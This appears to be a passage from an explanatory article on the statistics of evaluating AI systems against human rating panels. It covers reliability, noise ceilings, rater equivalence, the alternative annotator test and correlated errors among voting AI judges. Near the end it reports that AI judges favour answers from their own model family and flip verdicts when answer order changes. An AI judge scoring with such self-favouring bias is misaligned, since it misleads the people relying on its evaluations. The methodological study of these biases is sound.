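In a similar simulation with numerical ratings, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 judges per item, even with 1,000 items, to find a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the panel average). That is at least 25,000 ratings, compared with 1,000 or fewer in *Forest vs Tree*. One likely reason is that Homan and colleagues compared more similar models, and the number of ratings needed rises quickly as the difference between models shrinks.

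Larger panels help when a study measures absolute error, because errors in the panel average can obscure a program's own errors. Suppose one program gives every item its consensus value, another scores every item half a point too high, and a single judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. Measured against one judge, the programs have average absolute errors of 0.80 and 0.90. Measured against the average of 25 judges, they have errors of 0.16 and 0.50. If the total number of ratings is fixed, using 25 judges per item leaves one twenty-fifth as many items, but in this example the wider gap between the programs more than makes up for the loss.

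When Homan and colleagues compared two models by counting the items on which each was closer to the panel, they found that adding judges helped little and adding items helped more. If one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, a slightly different panel might change the first error to 0.11 without changing which model is closer.

### What the calculations leave out

All these calculations measure how well a result would repeat with similar judges. Both simulations draw human ratings independently around each item's own proportions or average, and they define the better model as the one that imitates people more closely. A model that made all the mistakes people share would count as perfect, so simulations of this kind can't show where shared error limits validity.

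A small panel can look adequate because its judges share a shortcut. In the grant experiment, reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. It was the only criterion on which fewer than ten reviewers could reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have counted publications and past grants, which gives consistent but not necessarily valid scores.

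Independent draws also do not capture the habits a judge carries from one item to the next. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation of their simulation.

### Planning a study

A researcher can combine these methods into a four-step plan: run a pilot, estimate the reliability, set a target and check the result. Suppose judges will rate 200 chatbot answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researcher will use their average ratings to test a scoring program.

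For the pilot, ten people from the intended population each rate 30 of the answers. The researcher should choose the answers at random, because a hand-picked mixture of excellent and terrible ones would make the judges look more reliable than they are. Ten judges are safer than two or three because, as Erosheva and colleagues warn, with only two or three ratings per item, standard methods can estimate a reliability of exactly zero when the true value is higher.

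Suppose the ratings of each answer have a variance of 1.0 around their average, and the 30 averages have a variance of 0.5. Individual error contributes 1.0/10, or 0.1, to the variance of the averages, leaving 0.4 for real differences between answers. The single-judge reliability is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 1.0), or 0.29. With only 30 answers, the lower 95% confidence limit is about 0.19.

The number of judges a study needs depends on how it will use the ratings. To reach a panel reliability of 0.80, it needs ten judges if the reliability of a single judge is 0.29, as estimated, and 18 if it is at the lower limit of that estimate. A study comparing the average helpfulness of two chatbots would do better to spend its money on one or two ratings each for many more answers. A study of how opinion divides would need more judges for each answer, including enough from every group of interest.

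The researcher doesn't have to commit to 18 judges at the start. Ten could rate all 200 answers, which would give a much better estimate of reliability than the pilot, and more could join if reliability was still too low. The decision to add judges should depend only on reliability, because a researcher who stops when the scoring program happens to look good will overstate its quality.

Once the ratings are in, the researcher should recalculate the reliability and check a random sample of answers against evidence from outside the panel. Using 14 judges instead of 18 would require 800 fewer ratings, and the savings could help fund the outside check. At the pilot's estimate, the panel's reliability would fall only from 0.88 to 0.85. At the lower limit, it would be about 0.77, slightly below the target.

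## Scoring AI systems against a human panel

If a program gave every chatbot answer its exact consensus value, its scores would still not correlate perfectly with the average of 14 people's ratings, because that average contains some individual error. The highest correlation we can expect from such a program is called the *noise ceiling*.

The averages of k judges correlate with the consensus values at √ICC(k), the index of reliability. Let c be the correlation between a system's scores and the consensus values. The individual error left in the averages is unrelated to those scores, provided that nobody trained the system on the same ratings, so the two correlations multiply:

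correlation with the panel average = c × √ICC(k)

Since c cannot exceed 1, the ceiling is √ICC(k). For a panel with a reliability of 0.85, it is 0.92.

The ceiling can be much lower when people disagree. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses street photographs to predict how safe a place feels, so that an app can suggest more reassuring walking routes. Participants in 70 sessions rated 494 images of Huddersfield, England, from 1 to 5, giving 3,669 ratings in total. Two people who rated the same image differed by 1.17 points on average, and the estimated reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. The ceiling is therefore 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

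The images had an average of 7.4 ratings each, and Parkinson and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.737 for that number. (They give a reliability of 0.525, whose square root is 0.725, but the difference hardly matters.) The system's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.262. Dividing that by the ceiling gives 0.36, an estimate of the system's correlation with the average of an unlimited panel. Disagreement among the raters therefore explains only a small part of the system's low score.

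Parkinson and colleagues also tested a second version of the system, which had scored 44% higher on a benchmark of 49 images. In Huddersfield it did no better than the first, with a correlation of 0.250. They suggest that something outside both versions limited their scores. They also mention that the 49 images used for training looked different from British street photographs, which is a more likely cause than the noise ceiling. The ceiling lowers both scores by about a quarter and leaves room for much higher ones.

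Their ceilings for other panel sizes are rough because sixteen of the images had about 64 ratings each and the rest had about five. If five is the better figure to use, a single rating has a reliability closer to 0.18, and the ceiling with ten ratings is 0.83. *Rho-Perfect* (2026) proposes a ceiling designed for such uneven data. Its square approximates the correlation between two separate panels, so researchers can check it by collecting a second set of ratings.

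The upper bound for an ideal model's expected correlation with the panel average is the square root of ICC(k). *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses ICC(k) itself, which is too low because it is the expected correlation with a second panel, which has errors of its own. Using ICC(k) in Huddersfield would have put the limit at 0.53 instead of 0.73.

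A system can have random error too, because retraining the same model from a different starting point often changes its predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the panel's reliability by the correlation between retrained copies before taking the square root. If the panel's reliability is 0.85 and the copies correlate at 0.80, the ceiling falls from 0.92 to 0.82.

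### Doing better than one person

The same reasoning gives the correlation between two groups of people. If m judges and k other judges rate the same items, their averages should correlate at

√(ICC(m) × ICC(k))

With a single-judge reliability of 0.40, the expected correlations with the average of ten judges are:

| Compared with the average of ten judges | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One further judge | 0.59 |
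| Mean of two further judges | 0.70 |
| Mean of three | 0.76 |
| Mean of five | 0.82 |
| Mean of ten | 0.87 |
| A system that outputs the consensus value | 0.93 |

Real ratings follow the formula closely. For the word ratings that Kolling and colleagues collected in three conditions, it predicts correlations of 0.54, 0.40 and 0.37 between one rater and the mean of four others. They observed 0.54, 0.39 and 0.37.

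Agreeing with the panel better than one person does is weak evidence of a system's quality, though researchers often report it. In the table, one judge correlates with the panel at only 0.59 because a single person's ratings contain a lot of individual error. A system can do better by correlating with the consensus values at just over 0.63, which leaves up to 60% of the variance in what the panel is meant to measure unexplained.

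In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of language learners in 140 recordings. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.979, which put the noise ceiling at 0.99. Single raters' correlations with the panel average were much lower, with a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73. A system that correlated with the panel average at 0.75 would beat at least half of the raters and still be far below the ceiling.

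Some studies make the comparison even easier for a system to win by setting its correlation with the panel average against the correlation between two individual judges. If two judges correlate at 0.40, a system needs a correlation of only 0.43 with the consensus values to score above 0.40 against the average of ten judges. A single judge correlates at 0.63 with the consensus, so any system between 0.43 and 0.63 would appear to outdo people while following the consensus less closely than one person does.

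*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes this comparison. It reports that an AI judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts far exceeded 0.158, the average correlation between two experts. But by the formula, one expert's ratings should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of 16 others, so the AI judge would have to exceed that figure to outperform a single expert. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) finds the same problem in essay marking, where researchers have long used the agreement between two markers as the standard for programs that predict the markers' average. This standard falls further below the highest agreement a program could reach with that average as the marking gets noisier.

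### Copying the shared error

These comparisons all treat the consensus value as the target. If judges share an error, a system can also lose points for being right.

In the earlier example of ten radiologists, the variances were 0.3 for the disease, 0.1 for shared error and 0.6 for individual error. A system that measured the disease perfectly would correlate with the panel's average at 0.81. A system that output the consensus value, including the shared error, would correlate with it at 0.93, but with the disease at only 0.87. Ranking the two systems by their agreement with the panel would put the less accurate one first.

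A system that gave the consensus value plus random error with a variance of 0.13 would match the perfect system's score of 0.81 against the panel, but it would correlate with the disease at only 0.75. Adding radiologists would not help, because against an unlimited panel the perfect system would score 0.87 and an exact copy of the consensus would score 1. A system trained on radiologists' ratings may well learn their shared error, since the dense tissue that misleads them is visible in the scans.

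The problem remains when researchers compare individuals with individuals. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three financial analysts and three AI models make 4,052 yes-or-no judgments about AI-written financial reports. On average, a model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time, and two analysts agreed 81.1%. Luan and colleagues used this as part of their case for leaving experts out of the main evaluation. But the models would produce the same pattern if they had learned the analysts' shared mistakes and made fewer individual mistakes than the analysts did.

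They also report that the two panels gave the same answer 98.67% of the time when each was unanimous. Those cases make up only 71% of the judgments. Across all judgments, the panels' majorities agreed 90.4% of the time.

### Leaving the judge out of the average

A comparison between a system and a person should at least use the same standard for both. If the panel average includes the person's own ratings, the person is partly being compared with themselves. With a single-judge reliability of 0.40, the ratings of one judge on a ten-judge panel correlate at 0.68 with the average of all ten, but at 0.59 with the average of the other nine. On a three-judge panel, the corresponding correlations are 0.77 and 0.48.

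The remedy is to leave each judge out in turn and score both that judge and the system against the average of the others. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses averages that include a participant's own answers to set an upper bound on how well any model could predict individual participants, and averages that leave those answers out to set a lower bound. In the ten-judge example, the best possible correlation with a single judge is 0.63, which lies between the bounds of 0.59 and 0.68.

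### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a formal test on this idea. It is meant to decide whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, and it works as follows:

1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures, for each item, how well that person's answer and the model's answer match those of the remaining people. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
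3. The researcher works out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
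5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The size of the allowance, ε, can change the result. Suppose a model matches the remaining experts better than the excluded expert on 20 of 100 items, does worse on 25 and ties on 55. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.80. The model wins with ε at 0.2 (p = 0.014) but not with ε at 0.1 (p = 0.23). A model can therefore pass the test while doing slightly worse than a person, and how much worse it can be depends on what the researcher thinks an expert's time is worth.

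Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. Adding four worked examples to the instructions raised that to nine. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of colour, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

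They also prove that to get a perfect score on their measure, a judge must always give the panel's majority label for categories and its mean for numerical ratings. A model whose answers were all correct would score lower than one that reproduced the panel's mistakes. The test can therefore justify replacing one member of a panel, but it cannot show that the panel was right.

Trying more models makes it more likely that at least one will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the marking of students' answers on 103 criteria. It tried about 56 combinations of model and instructions per criterion. At least one combination passed for 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all the combinations passed. A school that picked the best combination for each criterion would need to test it again on new answers, since some will have passed by chance.

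The test needs people who have each labelled many items, which large datasets often lack. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids this requirement by repeatedly drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one with the model's label, and checking whether agreement within the mixed panels is as high as within the all-human ones. This method also measures agreement, so a model that shares the panel's errors has the same advantage.

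### Rater equivalence

Beating one person is weak evidence of how good a system is, so it is more useful to know how many people it can match. In the paper that recommends scoring against one judge at a time, Resnick and colleagues propose *rater equivalence*, the size of the smallest human panel that performs as well as the system.

To find a system's rater equivalence, the researcher sets some human ratings aside as the standard and uses the rest to form panels of one, two, three or more people. The researcher then combines each panel's ratings, scores the result against the standard, and averages the scores for each panel size over many random draws. Plotting these averages against panel size gives the *power curve*. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score against the same standard.

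The correlations of 0.59, 0.70 and 0.76 for one, two and three judges are the first three points on such a curve. A system whose correlation with the same average is 0.75 has a rater equivalence of about 2.8. A fractional value means a mix of panel sizes, here three judges for 80% of the items and two for the rest.

Resnick and colleagues calculated rater equivalence for three existing systems:

- A program from Google's Jigsaw that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 people after an adjustment to its probabilities, and 4.24 before it.
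- A program that predicts whether people will find a news event credible was worth 0.48. It did no better than asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest.
- The votes that pictures had received on the website Reddit were worth 2.39 people for predicting which of two pictures someone would prefer, although most of the pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes.

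The figure for Jigsaw's program is uncertain because the power curve flattens as panels grow. In the example with a reliability of 0.40, going from five judges to ten raises the correlation by only 0.05, so a small error in the system's score can change its rater equivalence by several people. The program's original developers had put its rater equivalence between three and five people, using a different sample of comments and the majority of ten raters as the standard.

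Rater equivalence also depends on how the researcher combines the human answers. The Reddit votes matched a panel of 2.39 people when Resnick and colleagues used a method that learns from other items how far to trust a few votes. If two yes votes and one no vote are followed by another yes 90% of the time, the method predicts yes with a probability of 0.9. With simple vote shares, a single yes vote led to a near-certain prediction of yes, and the scoring rule heavily penalized this overconfidence. It then took 11.41 people to match Reddit, so a careless method can make a machine look several times better than it is.

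Shared error distorts this measure as well. The system that measured the disease perfectly scored 0.81 against the ten radiologists, the same score that the mean of four or five additional radiologists would get. It would therefore appear equivalent to 4.5 radiologists, even though no number of radiologists, averaged together, could match its accuracy.

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of comparison for the same AI judge, GPT-5. Thirty-six people in China rated how well each of ten types of advertisement would fit at 31 places in chatbot answers, for 310 ratings each. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human averages. Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with each person in turn, measuring both against the average of the other 35 people. GPT-5 came closer to that average than the person did in 29 of the 36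 comparisons, but its rater equivalence was only about two.

Both results are correct, but they give very different impressions. If the mean of two people correlates at 0.66 with a very large panel, one person should correlate at about 0.53 and the mean of three at about 0.74. So GPT-5 could beat four-fifths of the individuals and still lose to any ordinary panel of three. Averaging several AI judges helped only modestly, perhaps because their errors were more alike than people's.

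### When each item has a correct answer

Where an objective truth exists, even a precise score against human labels is weak evidence of accuracy. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the human labels are correct and a system agrees with 90% of the labels. With 1,000 items, a perfect system would agree with the 900 correct labels, but another system might repeat all 100 wrong labels and agree with 800 of the correct ones. Both score 90%, though the second is right on only 80% of the items.

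To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know both how often people are wrong and whether the system makes the same mistakes as they do. Without true answers, the researcher can only make an assumption about whether the mistakes are the same.

A larger panel brings the labels closer to the truth when judges' errors are independent. In one simulated case, a system is right 99% of the time, and judges correctly label 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. The system agrees with a single judge 74% of the time and with the majority of five judges 88% of the time, which is still 11 percentage points below its true accuracy.

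A larger panel can also put two systems in the wrong order. Resnick and colleagues describe three types of item:

| Correct answer | Share of items | People who say yes | System A is right | System B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| No | 40% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Yes | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

System A is right on 74% of all items and system B on 64%. A leads by 61.5% to 61.4% when they are scored against one person, but B leads by 63.3% to 63.1% when they are scored against the majority of three. The order changes because the majority of three is much more reliable than one judge on the items where B does well, but is still close to random on most of the items where A has its main advantage, since opinion on those is nearly split.

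The reversal is real but small, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge, and a study would need a huge number of items to detect a gap of 0.2 percentage points. It also shrinks and then disappears as the panel grows. B leads by less than 0.1 of a point with five judges, and A is ahead again with seven.

A shared error would do far more harm. If only 46% of people said yes to the last type of item, instead of 54%, most people would be wrong about it. Even an unlimited panel would then score B above A, 64% to 50%, although A would still be right more often by ten percentage points.

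### Replacing the panel with AI judges

Many researchers now replace human panels with several AI models that vote. The majority should be more accurate than any single model if the models come from different companies and make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI sets, and Kohli treated the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer.

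On the MNLI items, the models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. Nine such models are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the models voted independently. Each simulated model had the same error rates as the real one, calculated separately for items with different levels of human agreement.

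| Items | Equivalent number of judges | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel was never clearly better than its best member, though identifying that member requires knowing the correct answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If they had voted independently, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

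Using models from different companies barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the equivalent number fell to 1.94.

Reweighting the votes failed too. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and weights based on each model's known accuracy. Across the three sets and a fourth set, made up of paired chatbot answers, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority and a majority of independent votes. On the MNLI items, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weights based on the correlations between models closed 21% of the gap on the paired answers but did worse than a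 plain majority on one of the other sets. Similar weights had also failed with economic forecasts.

The ChaosNLI tests treat even a narrow human majority as correct, so when all nine models give the minority label, they are counted as sharing an error, though they may only share a reasonable reading of the sentence. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The paired chatbot answers, which were to questions with fixed correct answers, gave an equivalent number of 1.99.

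Kohli reports that human panels do about twice as well, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but that comparison is much less secure. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pooled ChaosNLI labels. The comparison also favored people, because the correct answer was the majority view of the same 100 people who supplied the labels. Any mistake that most of them made counted as correct, so a large enough human panel would have scored 100% however many errors its members shared.

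AI judges may also favour systems that resemble them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers written by other models from those families. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family received 3 to 8 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

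Changing the mix of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel in which every family had equal weight. Reversing the order of the two answers had a larger effect, changing which one a judge picked in 55% of cases. Two human researchers judged 400 of the pairs and agreed on 266. The AI panel gave the same verdict as the researchers on 57% of those 266 pairs, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them on 42%.
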